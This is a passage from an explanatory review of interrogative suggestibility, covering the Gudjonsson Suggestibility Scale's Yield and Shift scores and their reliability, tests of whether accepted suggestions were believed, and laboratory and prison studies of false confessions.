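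The total doesn't show any of this, and it can also hide vulnerability altogether. Someone who accepts two leading questions at first and five more after the criticism, with no other changes, has a total of 7. That is just below the British average, although the person's Shift (5, against an average of 2.9) and Yield 2 (7, against 5.6) are both above average. Hill reports that the psychologists James Baxter and Julian Boon criticized the total because an assessor who relied on it could miss people who are vulnerable mainly to pressure.

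Good statistical evidence supports keeping Yield and Shift separate. When Gudjonsson analyzed the answers of 195 people, the Yield and Shift items formed two separate factors. Yield 1 and Shift correlated at 0.24 among men and 0.15 among women, so one score is a poor predictor of the other.

It is less clear that Yield 1 measures uncertainty and Shift measures pressure. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from the 2026 study by Gudjonsson and colleagues, which used a questionnaire to ask people how prone they thought they were to remembering things that never happened. People who thought they were more prone to this tended to have higher Yield 1 scores (a correlation of 0.34), but their Shift scores were not significantly higher (0.10).

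The results for compliance are less consistent. If Shift measures giving in to pressure, people who describe themselves as compliant on the GCS should have higher Shift scores. In an early study of 119 adults they did, and compliance correlated somewhat more strongly with Shift (0.53) than with Yield 1 (0.40). But in the 2024 study of schoolchildren, compliance correlated more strongly with Yield 1 (0.50) than with Shift (0.17), as it did in the 2026 study (0.25 and 0.17). So politeness may explain some of Ben's ten acceptances, even though nobody had put any obvious pressure on him. Carla may have changed her answers because she gave in to pressure, or because being told she had made mistakes led her to doubt her memory. The difference between their profiles gives an assessor a reasonable first guess about each of them, which other evidence could overturn.

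### "No", "don't know" and "that wasn't in the story"

Recent studies separately count three ways of resisting a leading question. A person asked whether the bicycle got damaged might say "no", "I don't know", or "the story didn't say anything about damage". None of these answers adds to the Yield score, but they suggest different levels of *source monitoring*, or working out where a remembered detail came from.

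The explained rejection is the strongest form of resistance, because the person has to notice that the damage came from the question and not from the story, and be able to say so. A plain "no" also rejects the suggestion but leaves the reason unclear. The person may have compared the question with the story, or may just think that damage sounds unlikely. Gudjonsson and colleagues regard "don't know" as the weakest form, because the person has neither accepted the detail nor recognized that it wasn't in the story. They report that people who answer this way are more likely to yield or shift after criticism.

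In the 2024 study, the children accepted an average of 7.5 of the 15 leading questions in the first round. They said "no" to 4.7, gave an explained rejection to 1.9 and said "don't know" to 0.9. The number of explained rejections varied widely among the children, which suggests that a minority gave most of them.

*Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* tests what explained rejections measure. The 204 children in the study also listened to short stories and had to spot what was absurd in them. In one, a man is found locked in his room with his hands and feet tied, and people conclude that he did it alone. Children who were better at spotting absurdities gave more explained rejections on the GSS 2, with a correlation of 0.39 in the first round. Their ability was almost unrelated to how often they said "no" (0.07) or "don't know" (0.08).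 The link with explained rejections remained after the researchers adjusted for age, memory of the story and performance on vocabulary tasks, so verbal skill alone does not seem to explain it.

The evidence for the low opinion of "don't know" is weaker. In the 2026 study, adults who distrusted their memories gave fewer explained rejections, but they did not say "don't know" significantly more often. The answer may be too rare for correlations to reveal much. One pattern in the 2024 data points the other way. Children aged 13 to 15 said "don't know" more than twice as often as those aged 10 to 12 (1.3 times against 0.5), and they also accepted fewer leading questions. A child may need some independence to admit ignorance to an adult who seems to expect an answer. "Don't know" is also often the most accurate answer, and Hill notes that under official guidance in England and Wales, police interviewers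 should let witnesses know they can give it.

An assessor should therefore interpret "don't know" in context. If Anna says it calmly and sticks to it after the criticism, she has resisted the question. If she says it to nearly everything, including the neutral questions, she may remember very little of the story.

### How reliable the scores are

The table below reports several kinds of reliability, including Cronbach's alpha and scorer agreement (whether two people who mark the same answers get the same result). Because a person who has heard a story once may remember it, researchers check stability over time by comparing a person's GSS 1 and GSS 2 scores. Most of the figures come from Hill's review.

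| Measure | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, GSS 1 (original study) | 0.77 | – | 0.67 | – |
| Alpha, GSS 2 (129 men) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.79 | – |
| Alpha, GSS 2 (454 Italian children) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Scorer agreement, GSS 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GSS 1 with GSS 2, same session (28 adults) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GSS 1 with GSS 2, up to 18 months apart (90 forensic cases) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

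These figures are respectable for such a short test, and the GSS 2 is more consistent than the GSS 1. Unfortunately, Shift, the score meant to identify people like Carla, is the weakest in almost every row.

For a single person, the standard error is more useful than a correlation. Among the 90 forensic cases, the standard error of the total score was 2.5 points. Anna's total of 11 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true score from about 6 to 16. That range includes the British average, so it would be wrong to tell a court that her score proves she is unusually suggestible.

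The near-perfect agreement between scorers is also only partly reassuring, because it covers the marking but not how the examiner behaved. Hill describes experiments in which examiners raised or lowered people's scores by being abrupt or friendly. Two psychologists who would mark the same answers identically could therefore still get different answers from Anna.

Hein and colleagues gave the GSS 1 online, without an examiner, to 560 German students, who read the story on a screen and chose their answers from a list. They accepted an average of 1.4 leading questions, compared with between 3.9 and 5.5 in three face-to-face studies of German students. Alpha for Yield 1 fell to 0.43, at least partly because so few people yielded that scores varied little. The students could also reread the story for as long as they liked, and the list reminded them each time that they could answer "I do not know".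 The study cannot separate these influences from the absence of an examiner, but the result suggests that a GSS score depends heavily on the situation in which the test is given.

There is some evidence that the scores are related to how accurately people answer questions in other situations. In a 1984 study that Hill reviews, 45 people witnessed a staged event and a police officer questioned them about it a week later. Those with higher totals on the GSS 1 gave fewer accurate details (a correlation of −0.63) and more wrong ones (0.39). But 30 of the 45 had intellectual disabilities, so differences in memory and intelligence could explain much of the relationship. Also, none of the witnesses was a suspect, and people taking the GSS face no consequences for agreeing with a suggestion, such as that a bicycle was damaged.

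### What a "yes" leaves open

A "yes" to a leading question scores one point, whatever the reason for it. When Ben agrees that the bicycle got damaged, he may now picture it with a bent wheel, he may be guessing, or he may remember that the story mentioned no damage but think it rude to contradict the examiner.

Hill quotes Baxter and Boon on another possibility, that some people "appease first and don't ask themselves questions later". These people answer without searching their memory, so at that moment they neither believe the suggestion nor know it to be false.

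The 2013 paper *Interrogative suggestibility* says it is unresolved how much the scales measure real acceptance of the suggested material and how much they measure compliance with the interrogator. Anna's Yield 1 score of 6 shows that she went along with six details that were not in the story, but it does not show that she believed any of them, let alone the statement she signed for the police.

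## Testing whether an accepted suggestion was believed

Anna accepted six false details, and psychologists have two ways to find out which ones she believed. An examiner can ask her afterwards where each detail came from, or ask her to retell the story a week later and see whether any of the six appear.

### Asking where each detail came from

In two experiments described in the 2013 paper *Interrogative suggestibility*, Serena Mastroberardino and Francesco Marucci gave participants the GSS 2 and then a *source identification task*, which went through the same questions again. This time, participants said whether the relevant information had come from the story or from the questions, or that they did not know. For example, a participant might have agreed earlier that the bicycle got damaged. The researchers counted that answer as *internalized* if she now said the damage was in the story,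 and as *compliant* if she said it came from the questions.

In one experiment, everyone did this task straight after the GSS 2. In the other, half did it straight away and half after 24 hours. In both experiments, people gave more compliant answers than internalized ones. They internalized more during the first round of questions and complied more after the criticism. Mastroberardino and Marucci concluded that Yield 1 may reflect both belief and compliance, while Shift seems to reflect mostly compliance.

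In *Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited*, Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues (2024) put the compliant share in these experiments at up to about 12% for Yield and 13% for Shift, depending on the condition. These are probably shares of all answers, because compliant answers outnumbered internalized ones, which would be very unlikely if they were only 12% or 13% of the accepted answers. If so, at 12%, each person knowingly gave in on nearly two of the 15 leading questions on average.

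The people who waited 24 hours internalized less than those who did the task immediately, which is surprising because people tend to forget where they heard things. Perhaps some of the beliefs were real but faded within a day. Or perhaps people who had just told an examiner that the bicycle got damaged were reluctant to admit that the story never mentioned it, in which case the immediate test overestimates belief. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but both are reasons not to treat an immediate answer about sources as evidence of a lasting belief.

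### Saying yes while knowing better

In three further experiments, Polczyk and colleagues gave 574 people the GSS 2, then explained that it had measured suggestibility, not memory. They presented the 20 questions again and asked whether the information in each had been in the story. The table shows how often people had accepted a suggested detail in the first round, grouped by what they later said about it. It covers only those who answered the standard questions and received no help in resisting them.

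| What the person later said about the detail | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was in the story | 79% | 81% | 89% |
| Don't know | 38% | 45% | 38% |
| It was not in the story | 21% | 30% | 28% |

Each figure is based on 30 to 50 people. The top row is unsurprising, because people who think a detail was in the story would be expected to say yes to it. The bottom row is more important because it shows that people accepted a detail in more than a fifth of the cases where they recognized that it was not in the story. In another 2024 paper, also called *Interrogative suggestibility*, the same group found this kind of yielding in up to 34% of cases. These results are hard to reconcile with Gudjonsson's 2003 claim that people yield only if they fail to notice that the question does not match the story.

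An assessor who knows that Anna accepted a detail needs the reverse figure, the probability that Anna believed it. That depends on how many of the 15 details fall into each row. Suppose Anna recognized that 10 were not in the story, thought that 3 were, and was unsure about 2. At the rates in Experiment 2, she would have accepted about 3 of the 10, 2.4 of the 3 and 0.9 of the 2, or 6.3 altogether. Almost half of the details she accepted would be ones she knew were not in the story, even though she would have rejected about 7 of those 10. This split is invented and others are possible, but its total is close to the 6.0 that people in that group averaged.

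The effect of a warning provides some evidence that the source answers distinguish suggestions people believed from those they only went along with. In Experiment 1, the researchers warned some people beforehand that a few questions might be misleading. Among those who answered the standard questions, the warning cut acceptance of details they knew were not in the story from 21% to 9%. Acceptance of details they placed in the story fell from 79% to 69%, which could easily be chance. This pattern makes sense because a warning does little against a suggestion people haven't noticed. But only 73 people were in the second comparison, so the warning may have had a modest effect there too.

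The results for Shift fit less well with the idea that it is mostly compliance. In all three experiments, people were most likely to change an answer after the criticism when they did not know whether the detail had been in the story. They changed 41% to 45% of those answers, compared with 20% to 26% of the others. Uncertainty therefore seems to matter for Shift as well as for Yield.

### Knowing the source and believing it anyway

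Researchers usually describe knowingly accepting a false suggestion as compliance, but people may have another reason for doing it. Polczyk and colleagues compared these answers with GCS scores in 145 people and found almost no correlation (0.01). GCS scores were also almost uncorrelated with Yield in general (0.04). If these people were giving in to the examiner, we would expect them to have higher scores on the GCS, a questionnaire about giving in. However, the GCS also failed to predict behavior in the study of autistic and non-autistic adults, so it may be a poor predictor of compliance.

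The researchers suspect that many of these people did not trust their own memories. Nobody had told them beforehand that some questions were deliberately false, so someone who remembered no damage to the bicycle could reasonably think that she had missed it and that the examiner knew better. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, this would be informational rather than normative influence. People who recalled the story better were less likely to accept details they knew were absent from it (a correlation of −0.29), which fits this explanation.

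Dudek and Polczyk (2024), in *Memory distrust and suggestibility*, tested the role of doubt more directly. They gave 316 people a computerized version of the GSS and led some of them to doubt their memories. The doubt made people more suggestible when they had noticed that a question did not match the story. One would expect an effect in this case, because only someone who notices a conflict has to choose between her memory and the question. However, the researchers' main predictions about memory distrust failed, so this finding needs replication.

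A person can therefore correctly identify the source of a detail and still privately accept it. If the assessor asks Anna how she knows that she was at the desk on Friday evening, she will say that the officer told her about a recording. She is right about the source, and she believes she was at the desk because of it. The answer "that came from the questions" is good evidence against a false memory of the story, but much weaker evidence that the person disbelieved the detail.

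The answer "that was in the story" has a different weakness, because the person may still be complying with the tester. She has already agreed twice that the bicycle got damaged. If she now says the story never mentioned the damage, she has to admit that she made a mistake or was only being agreeable. Someone who hates conflict may stick to her earlier answer.

Explaining the real purpose of the test, as Polczyk and colleagues did, may reduce that pressure, but it can also make knowing concessions look more common than they were. People who have just learned that the questions were misleading can work out which details were probably false, and some will want to say that they knew all along. Polczyk and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have guessed correctly, and that choosing "not in the story" does not show how sure they were.

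### Waiting a week

In the other method, the person takes the GSS as usual and comes back a week later. The examiner then asks for everything she can remember of the story, without mentioning the suggested details. *Delayed suggestibility* is the number of details in her account that came from the leading questions, not counting confabulations. If Anna now mentions a damaged bicycle, she is volunteering the detail rather than agreeing to a question about it.

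Scores are usually very low. In the 2024 study of 454 Italian schoolchildren by Gudjonsson and colleagues, the children accepted an average of 7.5 leading questions but reported only 0.7 of a suggested detail a week later. By then they had also forgotten most of the real story, recalling about 10.6 of its 40 details (27%), so they had probably believed more of the suggested details than they reported. If they forgot those details at the same rate, they originally believed about 2.7 of them (0.71 / 0.265), roughly a third of those they accepted. This estimate is rough because a detail that an examiner brings up twice may be easier to remember than one heard once.

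A missing detail is therefore weak evidence of disbelief, and although a reported detail is much better evidence of belief, people can also report things they have only picked up from someone else. Kękuś, Dziubańska and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against misinformation*, seated people in pairs at a single screen that showed each of them a different version of the same crime. The partners then misled each other by answering questions about it, and later each took a memory test alone. When the researchers gave an extended warning about misinformation before this test, the partner's influence on the answers disappeared. If the false details had replaced people's own memories, a warning should have helped much less.

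An assessor could give a similar warning before the one-week recall. If the person still reported a suggested detail after the warning, that would be more convincing evidence of a changed memory, but the assessor could no longer compare the score with those from published studies.

### Compliance, memory distrust and what lasts

If some people accept suggestions to please the examiner and others because they doubt their memories, the two groups should differ in what they report a week later. Gudjonsson and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study of 229 Italian adults, who took the GSS 2, filled in the GCS, and returned after a week to retell the story.

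They also completed two questionnaires on *memory distrust*, which is doubt about one's own memory that leads a person to rely on what others say happened. The Memory Distrust Scale covers errors of commission, such as remembering something that never took place. It has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. The Squire Subjective Memory Questionnaire covers errors of omission, or failures to remember. People rate 18 aspects of their memory from −4 ("worse than ever before") to +4 ("better than ever before"), so a low score indicates distrust. The table shows how scores on the three questionnaires correlated with suggestibility.

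| | Compliance | Distrust: false memories | Everyday memory rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Yield 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Shift | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Delayed suggestibility | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Compliant people had accepted more leading questions, but a week later their accounts contained no more suggested details than anyone else's. People who thought themselves prone to false memories did report more of these details. Gudjonsson and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a clear boundary between compliance, which is social, and internalization, which involves a change in memory. A compliant person says yes to avoid displeasing the questioner and has no reason to keep the detail in her account afterward. A person who distrusts her memory may take the detail as a correction and remember it as part of the story.

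Delayed suggestibility scores showed no correlation with compliance. The scores were low enough that almost any correlation could be hard to detect, but they did correlate with memory distrust in the same people, so low scores alone do not explain the result.

The study also provides evidence in the long dispute over whether the GSS measures belief. After adjusting for age, sex, memory of the story and confabulation, the researchers found that compliance and distrust of the false-memory kind best predicted both Yield scores. This fits Mastroberardino and Marucci's view that Yield is a mixture, which Gudjonsson and colleagues also accept. Researchers still disagree about which cause matters most. Gudjonsson's group emphasizes confusion about sources, while Polczyk's emphasizes that people often yield without it. Either way, Yield is a poor measure of what people retain. Among the children,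 Yield 1 correlated with delayed suggestibility at only 0.22, and Shift was essentially unrelated to it (0.05).

### How firm the boundary is

One result in the 2026 study seems to contradict the boundary between compliance and suggestibility. Compliance on its own had no relationship with delayed suggestibility, but it was a significant predictor when Gudjonsson and colleagues used several measures together.

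A regression like this compares people who are alike on the other measures, which here included how many times they resisted a leading question in each of three ways ("no", "don't know" and an explained rejection). Anyone who does not resist a leading question accepts it, so people who match on all three kinds of resistance accepted the same number of suggestions. The regression therefore estimates whether compliant or less compliant people kept more of the suggested details when both had said yes equally often.

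The correlations indicate that the compliant people probably kept fewer. With only Yield 1 held constant, the standardized coefficient for compliance is

β = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation of compliance with delayed suggestibility (−0.03), r₂ is its correlation with Yield 1 (0.25), and r₃ is the correlation of Yield 1 with delayed suggestibility. Taking the children's value of 0.22 for r₃ gives a coefficient of about −0.09. If the full regression also gives a negative coefficient, it supports the boundary, because it means that a compliant person's yes is less likely to reflect belief. A positive coefficient would be a problem for it. The calculation leaves out most of the other measures, so it makes a negative coefficient likely but not certain.

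In the 2024 study of children, compliance correlated with delayed suggestibility at 0.12 overall, 0.09 among those aged 10 to 12 and 0.15 among those aged 13 to 15. Only the younger group's correlation was not statistically significant. The adults' correlation was −0.03, but with 229 people that is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.10, so the two studies may differ partly by chance.

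Compliant children seem to have retained more suggestions because they had accepted more. Compliance correlated with Yield 1 at 0.50, and Yield 1 with delayed suggestibility at 0.22. If accepting more suggestions were the only reason, compliance and delayed suggestibility should correlate at 0.50 × 0.22, or 0.11, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. After they controlled for how the children had resisted the questions, the remaining link was negligible (a standardized coefficient of 0.02). Compliance may lead people to accept more suggestions, some of which last, though it does not seem to make a suggestion last. A suspect like Tom who agrees just to keep the peace may therefore still retain some of the suggestions he accepts.

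Compliance and memory distrust may also overlap more than the 2026 results suggest. Gudjonsson and colleagues expected a relationship because an earlier study had found correlations of 0.32 between the GCS and the Memory Distrust Scale and −0.30 between the GCS and the Squire questionnaire. They found correlations of only 0.11 and 0.01, which they call surprising. If the true figure for the Memory Distrust Scale is nearer 0.32, memory distrust alone could produce a correlation of about 0.1 between compliance and delayed suggestibility (0.32 × 0.33). These may be separate processes, but the same suspect could be prone to both, since a person can hate conflict and also doubt his memory.

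It is also unclear whether memory distrust causes people to retain suggestions. The Memory Distrust Scale measures whether people think they remember things that never happened, and delayed suggestibility counts a few of these false memories. People who score high on both may have bad memories and know it. In the 2026 study, people with higher distrust also recalled less of the story (−0.20) and made up more details a week later (0.20).

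An experiment can separate these possibilities by creating doubt in some people and not in others. Dudek and Polczyk ran two such experiments and found little overall effect on suggestibility. They also measured distrust as a trait, specifically distrust about omissions, which was also unrelated to Yield and delayed suggestibility among the Italian adults, so their trait results conflict less with the 2026 study than they appear to. Their experiments do not show whether a fear of having false memories makes people easier to mislead.

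Unlike suspects, these volunteers had nothing at stake. A defendant may keep repeating a false detail because he is protecting someone or hoping for a shorter sentence. The researchers also excluded people who remembered unusually little of the story, and these people may have the most reason to distrust their memories. The boundary between compliance and belief may therefore be less clear among suspects than among these volunteers.

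### Interpreting one person's results

An assessor who has both kinds of evidence can consider each accepted detail separately.

| What the person does with an accepted detail | Most likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Places it in the story and reports it a week later | Her memory of the story has changed | She is sticking to her earlier answers |
| Places it in the story but does not report it later | She believed it at the time | She was still agreeing with the tester |
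| Places it in the questions and does not report it later | She conceded it without believing it | She trusted the examiner over her memory, then forgot the detail |
| Places it in the questions at first but reports it later | She lost track of where it came from | She decided that the examiner must have been right |

If the assessor uses both methods on one story, the source questions draw attention to the false details, and a person who has just identified them is less likely to report them a week later. The assessor can ask the source questions after the one-week recall, but by then the person may have forgotten where the details came from. It may be better to use the scale's two versions, with source questions after one story and a delayed recall of the other. The assessor would then have to compare overall patterns, because the suggested details in the two stories are different.

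Suppose Tom accepts eight leading questions, correctly says that seven of the details came from the questions, and retells the story a week later without any of them. These results and his GCS score of 15 are consistent with his claim that he goes along with things he does not believe. The results would support his claim less if he had said that most of the details came from the story, even if he had forgotten them all a week later.

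Suppose Anna places four of her six accepted details in the story and includes two when she retells it. Two is well above the children's average of 0.7 and suggests that she can take in false details from a stranger and still remember them a week later. A high score on the Memory Distrust Scale would strengthen this evidence only a little, since the scale's correlation of 0.33 with delayed suggestibility means that it accounts for about 11% of the differences between people. The assessor should also check how much of the real story Anna remembers, because two false details would be more striking in a full and accurate account than in one that is mostly guesswork.

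## Staged false accusations, and who signs and who believes

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale uses misleading questions about a stranger's handbag or a boy's bicycle, but a suspect is accused of doing something himself. Researchers cannot ethically accuse a volunteer of robbery and question him all night, so Saul Kassin, who had helped devise the three-part classification of false confessions, and his co-author Kiechel staged a milder accusation in a laboratory. In their experiment, reported in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), they recorded separately whether innocent people signed a confession and whether they came to believe it.

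### The forbidden key

Seventy-five students took part in what they thought was a study of reaction times. Another student, who was really the researchers' accomplice, read out letters for the participant to type. The experimenter had warned participants not to touch the ALT key, saying that it would crash the computer and destroy the data. After about a minute the computer crashed by design, and the experimenter accused the participant of pressing the key. None of the participants had pressed it, and at first they all denied it.

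Kassin and Kiechel varied two parts of this scene. Some students had to type 43 letters a minute and others 67, and the faster pace left students less sure of which keys they had hit. The accomplice then said either that she had seen the participant hit the key or that she had not.

The experimenter next asked the participant to sign a short statement: "I hit the ALT-key and caused the program to crash. Data were lost." Outside the room, a second accomplice, posing as a waiting participant who had overheard the commotion, asked what had happened. The researchers counted participants as having internalized the accusation if they accepted the blame in their answer. They also asked participants to reconstruct how the crash happened and noted any invented details. Rassin and Israëls (2014), in *False Confessions in the Lab*, give the results for each combination.

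| Typing pace and witness | Signed | Told the stranger they had done it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| All students | 69% | 28% | 9% |

These percentages fit groups of 23, 17, 18 and 17 students. With those group sizes, 52 of the 75 students signed, 21 accepted the blame in front of the stranger, and seven invented details. If everyone who accepted the blame had also signed, 31 students signed a confession but, like Tom in the car park, did not stand by it a few minutes later.

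The false witness made the biggest difference. Without her, 19 of 40 students signed, but only two accepted the blame when the stranger asked. With her, 33 of 35 signed and 19 accepted it. Fast typing had a smaller effect, raising the signing rate from 59% to 82% and the rate of accepting the blame from 20% to 38%. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the demand for a signature is mainly normative pressure, and on its own it produced many signatures but almost no belief. The witness's report is information about what happened, and adding it increased both.

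Rassin and Israëls give "I must have pressed the alt-key" as an example of an internalized reply. Like Anna's "must have done it", it is an inference that requires no memory of the act. Their example of an invented detail is a student who explains that a late night had left his head unclear. Only a third as many students invented details as accepted the blame, so even in this experiment most believers resembled Ofshe and Leo's persuaded confessor, who is convinced without remembering.

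### An accident that is easy to admit

People can brush a key without noticing, and the participants had just heard that pressing ALT would crash the computer. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that she would hit ALT without noticing, and a 5% chance that the computer would crash in that minute for some other reason. Once it crashes, the probability that she hit the key is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 51%, before anyone claims to have seen her do it. A student who reasoned this way could accept the blame without being unusually suggestible.

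Those figures are invented, and most students must have been more confident about what they had typed than the figures imply, since only two of the 40 without a witness accepted the blame. The experiment is still a better model of Anna, who remembered little of Friday evening, than of a suspect who knows where he was.

The students also had little to lose by confessing. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003), in *Individual differences and false confessions*, therefore added a penalty. Their 34 participants, all women studying psychology, stood to earn $10, and the confession stated that signing would cut this to $2. The forbidden key was SHIFT, and the adjacent letters Z, X and A came up occasionally to make a slip more plausible. After the crash, the experimenter herself insisted she had seen the participant hit the key. She repeated the request if the participant refused to sign,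 then left her alone for five minutes to think about what had happened.

Despite the penalty, 82% signed. Horselenberg and colleagues point out that this is more than the 69% in the original experiment, but that figure includes students whom no witness had accused. Among those who faced a false witness in the original experiment, 94% signed and 54% accepted the blame, compared with 82% and 42% in the new one. The loss of $8 may have deterred a few people, but it is hard to be sure because the groups were small and the procedure had changed in several other ways.

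In the new experiment, 58% of the women invented details, far more than in Kassin and Kiechel's. Horselenberg and colleagues suggest that this is because they asked what *could* have happened, while Kassin and Kiechel asked people to recall what *did* happen. More women offered details (19) than accepted full responsibility (14), so at least five described how they might have hit a key without being convinced that they had. A suspect who is asked how a crime could have happened can likewise give a detailed account that he does not believe.

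The measure of belief is also imperfect, because the stranger is still an audience. A student who has just signed a confession may prefer not to tell another student that it was false. She may also expect the witness, if still nearby, to contradict a denial. Horselenberg and colleagues reduced this problem by having their accomplice say that he had nothing to do with the experiment. They also counted only straightforward statements of responsibility. By Kelman's logic, a stricter test would be an anonymous answer given later, which nobody connected with the accusation would see. Many signers did not repeat their confession to the stranger, so his question does separate some compliance from belief, but some of those who repeated it may only have been trying to stay consistent with what they had signed.

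### Accusing people of something they would remember

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, objected that most real suspects are accused of a deliberate act and know whether they committed it, so they designed an accusation of that kind. A student and an accomplice solved logic problems, some as a team and some individually, under a rule against discussing the individual ones. In half of the sessions the accomplice asked for help with an individual problem, and most students gave it, which made them guilty. In the other half she did not ask, so the students were innocent.

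An experimenter who did not know which students were guilty then questioned each student in a small, bare room. He said that the pair had given the same wrong answer and that the professor in charge was upset and might treat it as cheating. He asked for a signed admission and, if the student refused, repeated the script up to three more times. With some students he also played the matter down (*minimization*), saying things like "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was". He offered others a deal. If they signed, they would keep their course credit and come back for one unpaid session, and if they refused, he would call in the professor. The table covers the 296 students kept in the analysis.

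| Tactic | Innocent students who signed | Guilty students who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 46% |
| Deal | 14% | 72% |
| Minimization | 18% | 81% |
| Both | 43% | 87% |

Overall, 20% of the innocent students signed, far fewer than in the computer-crash experiment. Students' knowledge of what they had done probably explains a good part of the difference, although an accusation of cheating is also more serious than one of clumsiness. Innocent students who heard the minimizing remarks felt under more pressure, rating it 5.2 out of 10 compared with 3.5 for those who did not. The deal changed the consequences of refusing, and minimization suggested that the consequences of signing would be minor, but neither tactic gave innocent students any reason to think they had cheated. This is the process that Ofshe and Leo describe, in which a suspect who still knows that he is innocent comes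 to see confession as the better choice.

The innocent students who signed were therefore mostly compliant. Russano and colleagues report only whether people signed, not what they believed, so a few exceptions are possible. For example, a student might have forgotten which problems were individual and concluded that she had discussed one of them by mistake.

### Which trait goes with signing, and which with believing

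If the two traits work as their definitions suggest, compliant people should be more likely to sign and suggestible people more likely to believe. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions*, a 2021 review by Otgaar and colleagues, collects the experiments that can test this. Its searches returned more than 1,000 results but only six usable experiments, all versions of the computer crash. *False Confessions*, a 2025 survey of the field, counts 17 studies that used the cheating design and 12 that used the crash. As of 2021, the reviewers knew of nobody who had measured personality traits in a cheating experiment.

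The review expresses each result as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The table gives the averages with their 95% confidence intervals. The intervals in the second row are calculated from the review's standard errors.

| Comparison | Suggestibility | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed or did not sign | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43) |
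| Believed or did not believe | 0.00 (−0.59 to 0.59) | 0.09 (−0.18 to 0.36) |

The only clear result is that suggestibility is related to signing, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The relationship is weak. With a d of 0.33, a randomly chosen signer would score higher on suggestibility than a randomly chosen non-signer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is about 1.5 points on the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which is less than the standard error of one person's total.

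On the results printed in the review, suggestibility and compliance predict signing about equally badly. The review's averages are 0.33 for suggestibility and 0.12 for compliance, but the gap is only about as large as its standard error, too small to conclude that only suggestibility predicts signing. The compliance average also looks low beside the results of the separate experiments, which are 0.48, 0.20, 0.97, −0.28 and 0.11. Their simple average is 0.30, the same as for the five suggestibility results, and weighting by the number of students changes neither average much. The review's calculation may have left out the 0.48, which came from a study of 196 students. Without it, the weighted compliance average would fall to about 0.15.

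The zero for suggestibility and belief is even less informative, because it averages two opposite results. Believers were less suggestible than the other participants in Horselenberg and colleagues' study (−0.42), but more suggestible in a study of 219 students by Klaver and colleagues (+0.42). The first result compares 13 believers with 18 others, so its margin of error runs from about −1.1 to 0.3. Weighted by study size, the average would be about 0.3. These experiments don't establish whether suggestible people are more likely to believe a false accusation. The three results for compliance and belief are −0.14, 0.43 and −0.09, and the positive one comes from a study that used a different questionnaire, the F-scale, instead of the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale.

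One problem with the computer crash experiment is that too many people sign. All 17 students signed in the fastest condition with a witness, so no trait could predict who would. Horselenberg and colleagues had trait scores for only six people who refused, so they would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations. The cheating experiment would be a better test for an effect of compliance, because the innocent students varied much more in whether they signed.

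### Suspects and prisoners

Studies of real suspects and prisoners produce much larger differences. On average, alleged false confessors score 1.09 standard deviations higher than comparison groups on suggestibility (0.75 to 1.43) and 1.28 higher on compliance (0.90 to 1.66). But the results vary widely between studies, and by the review's estimate, chance accounts for only about 1% of that variation. Much of the variation seems to depend on whom the researchers chose for comparison.

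| Comparison group | Suggestibility (d) | Compliance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects who resisted questioning or kept denying | 1.42, 1.98 and 2.66 | 1.98 and 2.20 |
| Other forensic referrals or patients | 0.67 and 0.68 | 0.89 and 1.13 |
| Icelandic prisoners who reported no false confession | 0 | 0.33 |

The first row exaggerates how far false confessors differ from ordinary suspects, because suspects who resist the police are an extreme group. An average of all the rows would not describe any of these comparisons. Nobody had established that any of the confessions was false.

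The Icelandic study found only small differences, but it is useful because it separated the kinds of false confession. In *The psychological characteristics of 'false confessors'* (1996), Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson compared 62 prisoners who said they had once confessed falsely to the police with other inmates. The 62 were more compliant, more antisocial and less emotionally stable, but on average no more suggestible. Those who said they had come to believe the accusation, however, had higher suggestibility scores than the other false confessors and confabulated more when they recalled the test story.

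The definitions predict this pattern. It also fits Gudjonsson and colleagues' later finding that compliant people retain no more suggested details than anyone else. It may also explain the zero in the table, because a small group of suggestible believers would hardly affect the average for all 62.

The pattern rests entirely on prisoners' own accounts, including whether the confession was false and whether they had believed it. A man who knows he is easily misled may also be readier to describe an old confession as something he once believed. Nearly half of the 62 said they had confessed to protect someone else, which doesn't obviously involve compliance or suggestibility. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between internalized and other false confessions on a larger scale.

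Even in Iceland, neither trait was the best predictor. In *False confessions*, Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson (2001) tested 33 characteristics of the 509 inmates, 62 of whom said they had confessed falsely. The best predictors were the number of previous prison terms and a questionnaire score reflecting antisocial personality. Together they identified only 32% of the alleged false confessors and classified 83% of all inmates correctly. Guessing that no inmate had ever confessed falsely would have classified about 88% correctly. Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson conclude that for some prisoners a false confession is part of a criminal way of life. A simpler possibility is that people with many convictions have had more police interviews, and so more chances to confess falsely.

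### The person or the situation

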